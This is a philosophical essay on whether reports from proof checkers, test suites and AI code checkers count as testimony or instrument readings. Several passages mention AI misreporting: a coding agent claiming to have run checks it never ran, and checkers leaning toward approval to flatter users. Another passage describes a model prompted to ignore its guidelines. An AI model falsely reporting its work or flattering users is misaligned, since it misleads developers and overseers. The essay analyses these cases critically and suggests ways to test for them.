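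Coding agents also weaken the comparison with the parrot somewhat. Sparrow and Flenady remark that ChatGPT can report that red things are not green but cannot stop when a light turns red. An agent that reports a failing test can then repair the code and rerun the test, so it does more than the two-year-old to act on its words. The premise about responsibility still holds, because nobody can hold the agent accountable if it doesn't follow through. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) similarly argue that an entity can make assertions only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They think that a language model fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but not the second.

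### Learning from words

Lackey argues that hearers learn from what speakers say, not from what speakers believe. In one of her cases, a devout creationist teaches at a primary school. The teacher thinks the theory of evolution is false but also thinks she has a duty to teach what the experts accept, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this and therefore doesn't know it, yet her pupils seem to come to know it from her.

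Lackey's other case is the consistent liar, a woman whose brain injury has left her with a habit of lying about the animals she sees. Her surgeon can't cure the habit, so he gives her a second lesion that makes her misidentify animals in a matching pattern. When she sees a deer, she believes that it is a horse and then, intending to lie, says that it was a deer. Her statements about animals are therefore almost always right, even though her beliefs about them are almost always wrong. Lackey holds that a neighbour who believes her can come to know that there was a deer, because her statement is reliable.

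The philosopher Billy Wheeler, whose work Freiman and Miller discuss, asks why an instrument can't testify if a testifier need not believe or know what she states. One answer is that both women have plenty of other beliefs. The teacher's statements are reliable because she believes she ought to teach accepted science. Her case shows that a speaker can testify without believing what she states, but not that a speaker can testify without having any beliefs.

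The liar is more like a machine. Her statements are accurate only because two lesions happen to cancel out, not because of her honesty or judgement, and an engineer could presumably build a device with the same two faults. If the neighbour gains knowledge from her, it is hard to see what her mental life adds to it. But a defender of the traditional view can use the same similarity to argue that the neighbour is unknowingly using her as an instrument.

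The same two cases bear on whether a source can pass on knowledge that it lacks. Philosophers have often compared testimony to a line of people passing buckets of water, in which nobody can pass on a bucket she isn't holding. The creationist teacher lacks the knowledge she passes on, but the biologists before her have it. Fricker similarly holds that the traveller may believe the airport announcement because it relays what is known. That explanation doesn't work for a new formal proof. Before Lean's kernel accepted the Signal proofs, nobody knew that all 6.5 million lines were valid. If people know it now, their knowledge began with the verdict of a program that presumably knows nothing. Likewise, nobody knew about the deer before the liar's neighbour did. Anyone who accepts that he knows should accept that knowledge can begin with a source that lacks it.

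This doesn't settle whether such knowledge comes by testimony, as Christopher Green thinks it does. Freiman and Miller report his argument that two beliefs belong in the same category if they have the same content and status, come from the same abilities and feel the same to the believer. A developer who reads "Approved" uses her ability to understand English whether a colleague or a program wrote it, so Green sees no need for a separate category. But beliefs can feel alike and still depend on different things. If she discovers that her colleague is a habitual liar, or that the program has been reading an old copy of the code, she loses her warrant in either case, but for very different reasons.

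### What has to cause the report

A statement can hardly be reliable unless it depends in some way on the facts. Šekrst sets two conditions on a language model's reports about itself, such as a claim to be conscious, and the second requires this dependence. Under the Reference Condition, a first-person report is about the system producing it only if "I" refers to that system. Under the Causation Condition, a report is testimonial evidence for a state only if that state helps produce the report.

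A recording of somebody saying that it is raining illustrates the second condition. The sentence may have been true and sincere when she spoke it, but today's weather has no influence on the recording, so the recording is no evidence about it. The condition does not require the report to be accurate or the speaker to be generally reliable. Šekrst's test is whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same. She cites Lackey for the view that a speaker must know what she says. Lackey's cases attack that view, but the condition doesn't depend on it.

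Šekrst tested two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers had published versions saved during training. Before it is trained on example conversations, a model only continues text. In 42,500 continuations by a Pythia model, the word "I" was attached to an AI only 62 times, all of them accidental on inspection. The finished OLMo 2 assistant did talk about itself, but its statements about itself depended on the prompt. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, and claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When Šekrst asked for a diary entry written as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts.

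Šekrst also traced where the denials came from. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred about 2,664 times per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in the example conversations, and 0.28 times per billion in the much larger collection of general text. People chose the example conversations without being able to check the wording against the model's internal states, so the denials are no better evidence than the claims to be conscious. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and she does not claim that the results apply to much larger ones.

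Her conditions also apply to an agent that reports, "I ran the checks and they passed." If several agents worked on the task and the last of them wrote the summary, "I" may not refer to the one that ran the checks. The second condition is that the sentence would have been different if the checks had failed. In a phantom invocation, the agent never ran the command it claims to have run, so the sentence would have been the same and is worth no more than the recording. An agent that can read the test log is more likely to meet the condition, because a failure in the log can change what it writes. The developer can also compare the sentence with the log, but there is no record that shows whether a model is conscious.

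Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, draws a similar contrast for statements about the outside world. The sentence "This sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" may come from a calibrated laboratory test, or from a language model that produces it because such numbers are common in that kind of text. The sentence means the same in both cases, but logs, standards and later checks can expose a mistake only in the laboratory case. Reynolds counts running code as a way to correct mistakes, because a model that runs its function and reads the failed test can revise its work. This does not apply to a model that writes the function in one go, even if its first attempt happens to be right.

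The causal link has to be with the fact being reported. In Yang and colleagues' example, the "All clean" report came from a real run of the linter but did not depend on the code being free of faults. Even the right causal link is not enough to make a report testimony, since a room's temperature helps cause a thermometer's reading and that reading is not testimony.

### New names for what machines do

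Freiman and Miller think that machines do something similar enough to testifying to be called quasi-testimony. They require that designers built the machine to produce words that people experience much as they would human testimony, and that the output conforms to a norm like the one that would apply to a person in the same situation. An automated airport announcement qualifies, because an employee making it would also have to give the correct gate. A medical scan doesn't qualify, because it contains no words. Unlike Nickel and Wheeler, they don't require that the machine be capable of insincerity, since this would exclude the automated announcement even though it does the same job as the employee's.

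Freiman and Miller say "quasi" because of four differences between machines and humans. They wrote in 2020 that machines could not be playful, followed scripts within narrow contexts, made different kinds of errors from humans, and had no moral worth. The first two differences no longer hold, because current language models can joke and move between subjects without a script. Freiman and Miller said that such changes would require people to rethink the notion.

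In his 2024 paper, Freiman proposes the narrower category of AI-testimony, with three conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or people can infer one from it.
- An AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved.
- The person receiving it experiences it much as she would experience testimony from a human, which is a matter of degree.

Freiman thinks that a person can come to know the proposition this way if it is also true. His second condition rules out a defibrillator that plays recorded instructions and a phone that reads out a text message from the owner's brother. He applies the notions of intention and trust only to the people and institutions behind the AI, and leaves open how responsibility divides among them. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (Weng Hong, 2026) also accepts AI testimony but considers "quasi-testimony" unnecessary,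 based on what it calls a "deceptive argument".

In a Virginia Tech master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new categories such as AI-testimony help, because someone who knows that an output is AI-testimony still doesn't know whether to believe it. The categories can also exclude important cases. Bell imagines a student who has several language models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in. The professor recognises the fraud but learns something about Soviet media from the essay. Because the student chose it, the essay may not count as AI-testimony under Freiman's second condition.

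Bell suggests treating an AI as if it were a human testifier, while presuming that it isn't one, much as scientists use one system as a model to study another. The comparison works for a given question if the features that determine the answer for humans have counterparts in AI systems, and no known difference undermines the comparison. For instance, a layperson can choose between two human experts by looking at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree. AI systems also have track records, and gaps in training data can bias them much as personal interests bias a person.

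This is sensible advice for choosing between two AI checkers, but it is less useful for deciding whether the developer may believe a checker by default. Bell lists sincerity and vulnerability to the consequences of one's judgements among the things that humans have and AI systems lack. Reid and Graham based the default right to believe people on features like these, namely a natural inclination to tell the truth and a fear of what happens to liars. Bell says we should not start from the comparison with testifiers when AIs obviously differ from them in a way that matters to the question, and this looks like such a case.

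### The people behind the checker

A third answer is that the report is testimony given by the people who built or deployed the machine. Nickel starts by arguing that a machine is the author of a message, and not just a medium for it, only if it produces the content through its own inferences and use of language, actively delivers it, and usually responds to relevance and evidence. A drive-through sign that gives each customer her number contributes too little to count as an author, while a program that writes a morning report on a baby in intensive care, using instrument readings and the baby's history, contributes a good deal.

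Being the author of a message is different from being responsible for it. Nickel proposes that law or convention can assign responsibility for a machine's words to a person or company, for whom the machine acts as a proxy speaker. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, likewise describe artificial speakers as proxies for the humans who create them. They also discuss recorded and conditional speech acts. A test suite fits the conditional kind well, because its author arranges in advance for the words "All tests pass" to appear if, and only if, no test fails.

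It is harder to say who could be asserting an AI checker's output about one particular library. Freiman and Miller report an objection of this kind from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. If a father's thermometer shows that his daughter has a temperature of 38.2°C, the manufacturer has assured users that the thermometer is generally accurate, but it has made no claim about her temperature. Similarly, the maker of an AI checker may have stated how often the model finds memory errors, but it has made no claim about the developer's library, which it has never heard of.

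*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises the further problem that speakers make commitments to the person they are talking to. A developer who has accepted a colleague's review can ask him why he missed an error. If the review came from a machine, she can claim damages from the company that provides it, if the contract allows, but the company made her no promise about this particular review that it could now explain or take back.

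The colleague who forwards the review to the developer might vouch for it instead. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a forum post by the user TsviBT, denies that passing on a model's text makes it one's own testimony. People who assert something risk some of their reputation and make themselves available for questions, and a person who would excuse a mistake by saying that it was only AI text has done neither. On this view, the colleague vouches for the review only if he is prepared to defend it. The developer could also question the model, but its reply would be a new output and need not reflect whatever produced the original verdict.

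### Where the answers disagree

The three answers divide the developer's four reports in different ways.

| Report | Only persons testify | Machines give a kind of testimony | People testify through the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Proof accepted: no memory errors" | Not testimony; people who have examined the proof checker can vouch for it | Quasi-testimony, but not AI-testimony, because a fixed program prints it | The proof checker's developers state that it accepts only valid proofs; the authors of the specification answer for what "no memory errors" means |
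| "All tests pass" | Not testimony; the authors of the tests can vouch for them | Quasi-testimony, but not AI-testimony | The authors of the tests state in advance what a pass means |
| "I found no memory errors. Approved." | Not testimony; somebody would have to vouch for the model's judgement | Both quasi-testimony and AI-testimony | The maker states at most how often the model is right |
| "I ran the checks and they passed" | Not testimony; somebody would have to know whether the checks took place | Both quasi-testimony and AI-testimony | Probably nobody, unless a person has read the log |

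Freiman's category of AI-testimony includes the two reports from trained models but not the two from fixed programs. The developer generally has better grounds for believing the fixed programs' reports, because people can understand the programs' procedures and she can repeat their checks. As Bell suspected, she therefore cannot use the label to decide what to believe. The third answer works best for the proof checker and the test suite, because people decided in advance exactly what their words would mean. It works worst for the agent, even though the agent's sentence sounds most like a person giving their word.

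Sparrow and Flenady agree with Nickel that only people can answer for a report, but they disagree about what makes a person answerable. Suppose a contract makes a vendor liable for any memory error that its AI checker misses, and the vendor's engineers have no idea how well the checker works on this kind of code. On Nickel's account, the report has a responsible speaker because the contract assigns one. Sparrow and Flenady would say that there is somebody to blame under the contract, but that nobody was in a position to vouch for the review. The contract might still be useful evidence, since a vendor that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to measure them.

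The disagreement also affects how much an anti-reductionist default right to believe testimony could cover. If only persons testify, the right doesn't cover any of the developer's four reports as they stand. If people testify through machines, it covers whatever those people have actually asserted, for example that Lean's kernel applies its rules correctly. To form a belief about her image library on that basis, the developer must also assume that the program ran on her computer as described, which is an assumption about how a device behaved on one occasion.

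## Is a machine's report better understood as an instrument reading?

A person with a fever can learn her temperature from a thermometer without anybody telling her. Mercury expands steadily as it warms, so the height of the column depends on her temperature. The maker marked the scale by comparing the column with known temperatures. The thermometer works only within a limited range, which the scale shows. A faulty thermometer shows everyone the same wrong temperature, whatever they hope to see.

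An instrument's reading must be linked to the quantity it measures, but the user doesn't have to understand the link. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) points out that seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before the concept of pH existed. They had good reason to think that a steady physical process connected the instrument to what it measured, and they had learned the conditions under which it worked.

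Calibrating thermometers is hard because there is no perfect one to compare them with. Freiman and Miller retell Hasok Chang's history of the problem. Thermometers filled with different liquids could agree at 0 and 100 degrees Celsius and still disagree in the same lukewarm bath. Guided by theories about the likely causes, scientists adjusted the thermometers until they agreed as closely as possible, then used the best ones as the standard for the next generation.

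An instrument can be useful even when it is always wrong. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, describes keeping a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late. When it shows 1:55, he knows the time is about 1:45. He could learn nothing from a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. Iizuka concludes that an instrument needs stability, meaning a constant relation between its output and the world, so that a reader who knows the relation can work out the true value from the output.

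### Reading a device and taking someone's word

Sanford Goldberg calls a belief instrument-based if a person forms it by relying on a device's output, and testimony-based if she forms it by relying on another speaker's testimony. He thinks the two differ in how people can criticise the source. A colleague who reviews the image library may have reasoned carelessly, ignored evidence or spoken too soon. A thermometer can be inaccurate but not careless. Goldberg holds that only beings that form beliefs are open to the full range of such criticism.

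This difference affects how Goldberg assesses the hearer's belief. Gerken, in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, calls the central claim of Goldberg's book the extendedness hypothesis, the hypothesis that the reliability of a testimonial belief depends partly on the thinking that produced the testimony. If the colleague's review was sloppy, that sloppy thinking is part of the process that led to the developer's belief, even though it took place in someone else's head. Goldberg does not extend the process to mere instruments. A faulty thermometer is more like bad light, part of the circumstances in which she forms her belief.

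Goldberg also thinks that once a hearer has run out of her own reasons, testimony gives her the right to "pass the epistemic buck" by holding the speaker responsible for the rest of the justification. Faulkner (2007), in his review *Lackey and Sosa, "The Epistemology of Testimony"*, asks how running out of reasons could change what justifies her belief. That is a fair question about justification, but the right to pass the buck still makes a practical difference. If the developer's manager questions her belief, she can send him to her colleague and expect the colleague to have an answer, whereas if she sent him to a thermometer, he could only read it again.

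Ernest Sosa argued in 2006 that testimony and instruments are much closer than this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People rely on satellite navigation and mobile phones with little idea of how they work, presuming that they are reliable.
2. Language is also an instrument. A speaker uses it to show what she thinks, and a hearer uses it to find out.
3. The hearer relies on this instrument in the same way, because a sincere and competent speaker would not easily say something without thinking it.
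4. So learning from testimony depends on learning from an instrument.

Faulkner notes that philosophers who compare speakers to instruments are usually reductionists. They hold that experience shows certain speakers to be reliable, as it does with certain gauges. Sosa instead concludes that testimony, like the senses, provides "default rational justification". He counts eyes and ears as instruments, the ones people depend on most. Nobody can gather evidence that the senses are reliable without using them, so people have to begin by trusting them without such evidence. He doesn't extend this default to manufactured devices. Someone who relies on satellite navigation needs a basis for presuming it reliable, such as her own experience with it or another person's recommendation.

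If Sosa is right, it matters much less whether a verification report is testimony. The developer can ask how easily "Approved" could have appeared above faulty code, rather than whether an AI checker asserts anything. She must still decide whether she may presume that such an error could not easily happen or needs a basis for believing so. Sosa allows that presumption for human speech but not for satellite navigation, and an AI checker is a manufactured device that produces something very like human speech.

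Freiman and Miller object that people say a great many false things, so if knowledge from testimony depended on its general reliability, nobody would get any. This objection conflates the step from a speaker's words to what he thinks with the step from what he thinks to how things are. If a man sincerely says that a shop is open when it closed an hour ago, his words accurately show what he thinks, which is what Sosa's third premise requires. False testimony is a real problem for the second step, because what he thinks about the shop is wrong. With an AI checker, even the step from the words to whatever lies behind them is doubtful, because a written review need not match the computation that produced the verdict.

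A Sheffield doctoral thesis, *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* (2014), raises a different objection. On a view like Sosa's, a listener works out for herself that a statement is true, as she might work out a tree's age from its rings. The thesis instead defends a version of the bucket picture, in which a speaker who knows something can pass on her justification along with the knowledge. If so, a colleague who has read the library line by line can pass on her justification to the developer, but a thermometer can't, because it has no justification for its reading.

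### Informants and mere sources

The philosopher Edward Craig drew a similar distinction in 1990 between an informant and a mere source of information. Miranda Fricker (not the local reductionist Elizabeth Fricker) later used it in her work on injustice. An informant is an agent who conveys information, while a source is a state of affairs from which an inquirer can gather it. One person can be both. If a colleague hesitates and then says the code is fine, he is an informant about the code, and his hesitation is a source of information about his doubts.

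In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) argues that people ordinarily treat conversational AI systems as informants. They argue with the answers, accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, and get annoyed by evasions, which nobody does with a thermometer. But when a system makes a claim about its own inner states, such as finding a problem interesting, the same people tend to dismiss it as mere output. Petruzella thinks this switch is suspicious because it happens where taking the system seriously might create moral obligations. He compares it to what Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credit because of the group the speaker belongs to. He asks that people either evaluate such claims by the procedures they use for other testimony or treat AI output as mere data on every subject. He doesn't claim that AI systems have inner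 states.

A company could make a similar switch with verification reports. It might tell customers that its AI checker had reviewed and approved a product, as though an engineer had done it, then insist after a failure that the checker was only a tool. Petruzella's demand for consistency seems reasonable here. His further claim, that people who rely on AI output have already given it standing as testimony, is less convincing. People also rely on thermometers without giving their readings that standing. Arguing with a model doesn't show that a user regards it as an informant, either. She may push back because a second attempt is often better, just as she might tap a gauge that sticks.

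Petruzella also describes a "credibility trap", the problem Šekrst found with models' denials of being conscious. Training may have produced the statement whether or not it is true. Verification reports can have the same problem. If the people who rated a model's reviews during training preferred those that approved their work, "Approved" may partly reflect that preference. Unlike a researcher studying machine consciousness, the developer can test for this by giving the checker code she knows is faulty and seeing whether it still approves.

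### Where the comparison with a thermometer breaks down

Philosophers who write about instruments have mostly had dials and gauges in mind. Keith Lehrer requires the user to accept that the instrument is trustworthy and to be able to answer objections to relying on it. Alan Millar's example is a driver who sees from the gauge that the tank is half full. The fuel level determines the needle's position, and the driver can recognise what that position indicates. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) objects that such accounts examine the device and the user's eyesight but neglect the content of the resulting belief.

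A gauge differs from an AI checker in that it measures one quantity, and its maker settled in advance what each reading means. A car display that read "Tank half full" would still be a gauge, so the use of words isn't what sets the checker apart. The developer can ask the checker about memory errors, the licence, or whether the library will still work on next year's phones, and she will get a fluent answer each time. Somebody may have measured how often the checker is right about memory errors, but that figure is no guide to its answers about licences, and the answers come with no warning when she asks about something it hasn't been tested on.

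Even for memory errors, it is hard to say where the scale ends. Duede explains why a good track record doesn't settle this for deep learning, the method behind modern AI models, which adjusts a large neural network until its outputs fit the training examples. Developers then test the network on new examples. If these come from the same population as the training data, a high score is good evidence about that population. But training can produce many networks that score equally well and behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also common enough, taken together, that a test set will miss many of them. Since nobody can tell which rules a network follows by inspecting it, scientists can rarely predict where it will fail.

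The alchemists had only a track record for litmus, but it was good enough. The same physical process was at work each time, so they could expect the next acid to act on the dye as previous ones had. The developer has no comparable reason to expect the next library to resemble earlier ones in the respects the AI checker responds to, because nobody knows what those respects are.

### Neither instrument nor expert

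Duede divides instruments into two kinds by what produces their results. Physically mediated instruments, such as thermometers, exploit a causal process. In a Geiger counter, a charged particle passing through a gas frees an electron, which frees more electrons, until the charge is large enough to detect. Theoretically mediated instruments carry out a procedure based on known principles. His main example is a computer simulation that approximates the solution to a set of equations. Someone could do the same calculation with pen and paper, though it might take very long.

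He argues that a deep learning model belongs to neither kind. It runs on a physical machine, but its output depends on a mathematical function, not on direct causal contact with what it describes. People know every multiplication in the procedure it carries out, but to trust that procedure as they trust a simulation, they would also have to know which principles it implements and when those principles apply. He wrote in 2022 that current methods for explaining neural networks mostly estimate how the output would change if the input changed slightly, which doesn't reveal general rules.

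The remaining familiar option is to treat the model as an expert. An expert's reliability depends on having good reasons for what she claims. In Duede's example, a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but he knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other experts have reviewed her work. Those facts support his belief only because they indicate that a good proof exists and that somebody can evaluate it. Duede grants, for the sake of argument, that a deep learning model has reasons for its outputs. But nobody could evaluate them, so a good reputation would not indicate that the model has good reasons that somebody can evaluate.

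This part of his argument needs some adjustment for AI checkers that write reviews. If a checker reports that a loop copies one byte too many, the developer can look at the loop. Whether the reason is good doesn't depend on what went on inside the network, and once she has confirmed it, she no longer has to take the checker's word for it. But this works much better for reports of errors than for approvals. A review that finds no errors can list the files and describe what the code does, but she can't look at any one line to confirm that the whole program is correct. "Approved" is therefore the verdict with the least checkable support, and also the one most likely to end the inquiry. A formal proof doesn't have this weakness, since it gives a reason to believe that errors are absent, and a program can check each step.

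Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that the justification will be of a new kind. Researchers would have to study the models themselves by observation and experiment, as they study other things in nature.

### Freiman's third category and Iizuka's alternative

Freiman (2023) proposes a category of technology-based belief, in which the source is nonhuman, like an instrument, but the content is in natural language, like testimony. He considers whether the output might instead be the testimony of a group, and rejects two candidates. The first is the people who wrote the training text, who never intended to tell the user anything. The second is an expert community. Meteorologists interpret their models for the public when they issue a hurricane warning, but the user of a conversational AI deals with its output directly.

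Iizuka objects that this is only a sketch, since Freiman doesn't explain when a technology-based belief is justified. Unlike Freiman's later category of AI-testimony, the sketch also seems to group "Proof accepted: no memory errors" with an AI checker's "Approved", because both are sentences from a machine. This makes it even less useful for deciding what to believe.

Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the recipient uses the output. She regards the source as a testifier if she takes the output at face value, and as an instrument if she treats it as a sign from which to work out something else. People can also treat human speakers as instruments. Iizuka imagines a visitor who sees all colours reversed and says that the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied the visitor correctly concludes that the sky is blue. Iizuka treats ChatGPT's translations into Japanese in much the same way. When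 he used it to translate philosophical texts, it often rendered "defeat", in the sense of defeating a justification, with a word for losing a battle or a lawsuit. Once he had noticed the pattern, he could replace the word himself.

The two attitudes require different things of the source. A source that a person regards as an instrument must be stable, and she must have proper grounds for believing that it is and a reliable way of interpreting its output. If she regards it as a testifier, her success depends on how often it is right and on how well she can filter out its mistakes. Iizuka illustrates the effect of filtering with a simple model. Suppose that the AI states something true with probability *a*, and that the recipient correctly sorts true statements from false ones with probability *b*. She believes the statements that pass her filter and ignores the rest. By Bayes' theorem, the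 probability that a statement she believes is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the AI is right 60% of the time and the recipient sorts correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the statements she believes will be true. The result depends heavily on the filter. If she sorts no better than a coin toss, *b* = 0.5 and the formula reduces to *a*, so the statements she believes are true exactly as often as the AI's statements are. The developer, who has not studied the library's code, is probably close to that position when she reads "I found no memory errors". The model also assumes that she is equally good at catching every kind of mistake, but the errors an AI checker misses may be the ones that people find hardest to see. Iizuka also cautions that people who unconsciously treat an AI as human may apply the wrong filter.

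His taxonomy helps describe how experienced programmers work with AI checkers. A developer who has noticed that a checker approves almost any short change might read its "Approved" as "no obvious mistakes". She can learn a checker's tendencies faster than a colleague's because she can submit the same code many times and compare results with other users. But her knowledge may go out of date when the provider replaces the model, and a checker that gives different verdicts on the same code lacks the stability an instrument needs.

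The taxonomy also combines taking a report at face value with regarding its source as a testifier, though a person can do the first without the second. Suppose the developer has tested a checker on hundreds of libraries with known faults, found it almost always right, and so believes its latest verdict exactly as written. Because she takes the output at face value, the taxonomy would classify her as regarding the checker as a testifier. Yet she trusts it for the reasons she would trust a thermometer, and never supposes that it is trying to tell her the truth.

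### A thermometer, a proof checker and an AI checker

The proof checker fits Duede's theoretically mediated kind very well. He argues that people may rely on a simulation nobody could check by hand in practice, provided that they can examine the procedure and the procedure rests on accepted principles. The same reasoning applies to Lean's kernel and the millions of lines of proof it accepted for Signal. An AI checker differs from both the thermometer and the proof checker on almost every point that matters for trusting an instrument.

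| Feature | Thermometer | Proof checker | AI checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link between fact and output | A physical process, such as the expansion of mercury | Fixed rules that people wrote and can read | A function that came out of training and that people can't interpret |
| Grounds for thinking it works | Comparison with known temperatures | Study of the rules and the code | Trials on items with known faults |
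| Range | Marked on the scale | Any proof in its formal language | Uncertain beyond the kinds of item people have tried |
| Meaning of the output | One quantity in an agreed unit | A certain formal statement follows from certain assumptions | Whatever the sentence means, on any subject the user raises |
| Repeating the check | Gives nearly the same reading | Gives the same verdict | May give a different verdict |
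| Typical failure | Drift or breakage | A bug in the checker, or a formal statement that doesn't match what the user wanted | Missed or invented faults, perhaps with a lean towards approval |

An AI checker may lean towards approval in a way that a thermometer cannot. A thermometer that reads two degrees low does so whatever its user hopes to see. An AI checker takes in the user's message along with the code, so its verdict might change if she mentions that she is in a hurry or that she thinks the code is fine.

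### What turns on the label

Calling a report an instrument reading doesn't by itself oblige the developer to collect evidence before she believes it. A traveller seems as entitled to believe a station clock as a local's directions, although she knows nothing about that particular clock. A reductionist will answer that she has long experience of clocks, but an anti-reductionist can point to a child who has only just learned to tell the time. So the dispute about testimony has a close parallel for instruments, and anyone who grants a default right to believe the clock has to explain what makes that right reasonable. Part of the explanation is presumably that towns repair their clocks and people complain when a clock is wrong. A draft US rule of evidence also treats simple instruments more leniently than other machines. All this gives little support for believing an AI checker by default, because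 its failures are harder to notice and few people have settled expectations about it.

The label affects what evidence the developer thinks to ask for. If she regards the AI checker as an instrument, she will want to know how often it missed memory errors in image decoders like hers, whether that rate was measured on the version she is using, and whether it gives the same verdict when run again on the same code. If she regards it as a testifier, she will ask, as she would about a witness, whether it was in a position to know and whether it tends to tell people what they want to hear.

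She has good reason to ask both sets of questions, but she can't answer the ones meant for a witness by asking the checker, because a reply of "Yes, I'm sure" would be just another output. She can test for flattery as an instrument maker tests for the effect of damp, by changing one condition and keeping the rest the same. For example, she could submit the same faulty code several times, with and without a note saying that it is probably fine, and compare the verdicts.

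## Can one be entitled to believe a computer's verdict without evidence that it is reliable?

Philosophers began to argue about this in the late 1970s, over a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. The mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published the proof in 1977, and nobody could check it without a computer. The computer was an ordinary one, running a program that its authors understood.

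The proof rules out a smallest counterexample. If some maps needed five colours, there would be one with as few regions as possible, and four colours would be enough for every smaller map. Appel and Haken compiled a list of 1,834 configurations, which are patterns of neighbouring regions. They showed that the list is unavoidable, meaning that the smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of the patterns. They also showed that each pattern is reducible, meaning that if a map contains it, one can turn a four-colouring of some smaller map into a four-colouring of the whole. The smallest counterexample could therefore be coloured with four colours, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five, so no counterexample exists.

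People checked by hand that the list was unavoidable, which took over 400 pages. The computer checked that the patterns were reducible. According to the encyclopedia article *Four color theorem*, this took over a thousand hours, and a second check with different programs and computers confirmed the result. Secco and Pereira note in *Proofs Versus Experiments* that some mathematicians complained that the proof lacked structure and elegance. Philosophers were more interested in what kind of knowledge it gave, since no human had followed the whole argument.

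### Tymoczko's premise

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians did know the theorem, but only in the way that scientists know the result of an experiment. As Duede and Davey explain in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, he thought their knowledge depended on a premise about computers. Applied to the configurations, the argument runs:

1. A carefully written program reported that all 1,834 configurations are reducible.
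2. Carefully written programs reliably output true claims.
3. So all 1,834 configurations are reducible.

The second premise is a claim about a piece of equipment, so people can learn it only from experience with computers. Tymoczko therefore held that mathematicians can know the theorem only a posteriori, that is, from experience. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his view that this knowledge is subject to "the uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program". He also thought that anyone who accepts the result as a theorem has changed what the word "proof" means.

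Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied to Tymoczko that mathematics had always been partly empirical, so the computer had changed nothing. Swart (1980) argued that mathematical truths are a priori, or independent of experience, however people arrive at them, and proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. But Tymoczko's point was about how people know the theorem, and someone can know an a priori truth solely from experience, as a pupil might after learning that 7 times 8 is 56 by counting eggs.

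Tymoczko held a view of computers that epistemologists of testimony would call reductionist. He thought that Appel and Haken needed a reason to believe their computer was reliable, and that they had one.

### Burge's reply

Tyler Burge, who defended a default right to believe human speakers, argued in 1998 that Appel and Haken didn't need the premise about programs. Duede and Davey agree with him. In their account, his argument starts from the way mathematicians use memory:

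1. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof needs a lemma, a smaller result that she proved earlier. She remembers having proved it and carries on.
2. She infers the next line from the lemma, and not from the fact that she remembers it. Otherwise mathematical papers would be full of claims about their authors' memories, and their results would all be empirical.
3. So memory is a resource that reason may draw on without testing it first. Eyesight is another, when she reads her own notes.
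4. Appel and Haken's program went through the configurations as they would have done, only faster and without getting tired. They could in principle have said at any moment which one it was working on and what it was doing.
5. So the computer was also a resource for their reason, and they were entitled to accept its output unless they had a reason not to.

Burge's general rule is that "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed". A thermometer isn't such a resource, because trusting one involves more than reasoning.

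On this view, a malfunction is a defeater, so Appel and Haken would have lost their warrant if they had learned that the computer was faulty that month. But they didn't have to rule out a fault before believing the result, just as the mathematician doesn't have to take a memory test before using her lemma.

This default entitlement still depends on the computer being reliable, although the believer doesn't have to show that it is. If Appel and Haken's computer had regularly miscalculated, their trust in it would have been blameless but would have given them no warrant to believe its results.

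However, the comparison with memory is incomplete, because the mathematician once worked out her lemma herself, whereas nobody had ever worked out the computer's verdicts on most of the 1,834 configurations. Memory shows how a warrant can last from Monday to Tuesday, but not how one can first arise inside a machine. To explain that, Burge has to rely on the fourth step, in which the program follows a procedure that its users understand and could have followed themselves, so the argument depends mostly on that step.

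### What the critics attacked, and what Burge gave up

In the 1990s, Burge claimed that people may believe such sources by default and that the resulting warrant can be a priori, meaning that sense experience adds nothing to its force. He said the same about testimony. As Malmgren (2006) describes his view, a hearer receives the kind of warrant the speaker had, just as a person who remembers something keeps the kind of warrant she had when she learned it. A pupil who takes her teacher's word for Pythagoras's theorem could thus know it a priori without having seen a proof. She has to hear the teacher's words, but Burge thought that hearing them only triggers her understanding, as a diagram can help someone grasp a proof in geometry.

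Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, argue that hearing has a larger role than this. Suppose a student grasps a proof with the help of a diagram and later gets evidence that she hallucinated the diagram. She still understands the proof, so she still has reason to believe its conclusion. Now suppose Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner, and Ben later gets evidence that he hallucinated her saying it. He no longer has any reason to believe the sign is there. Likewise, Appel and Haken would have had no grounds for believing the theorem if they had only dreamt the printout.

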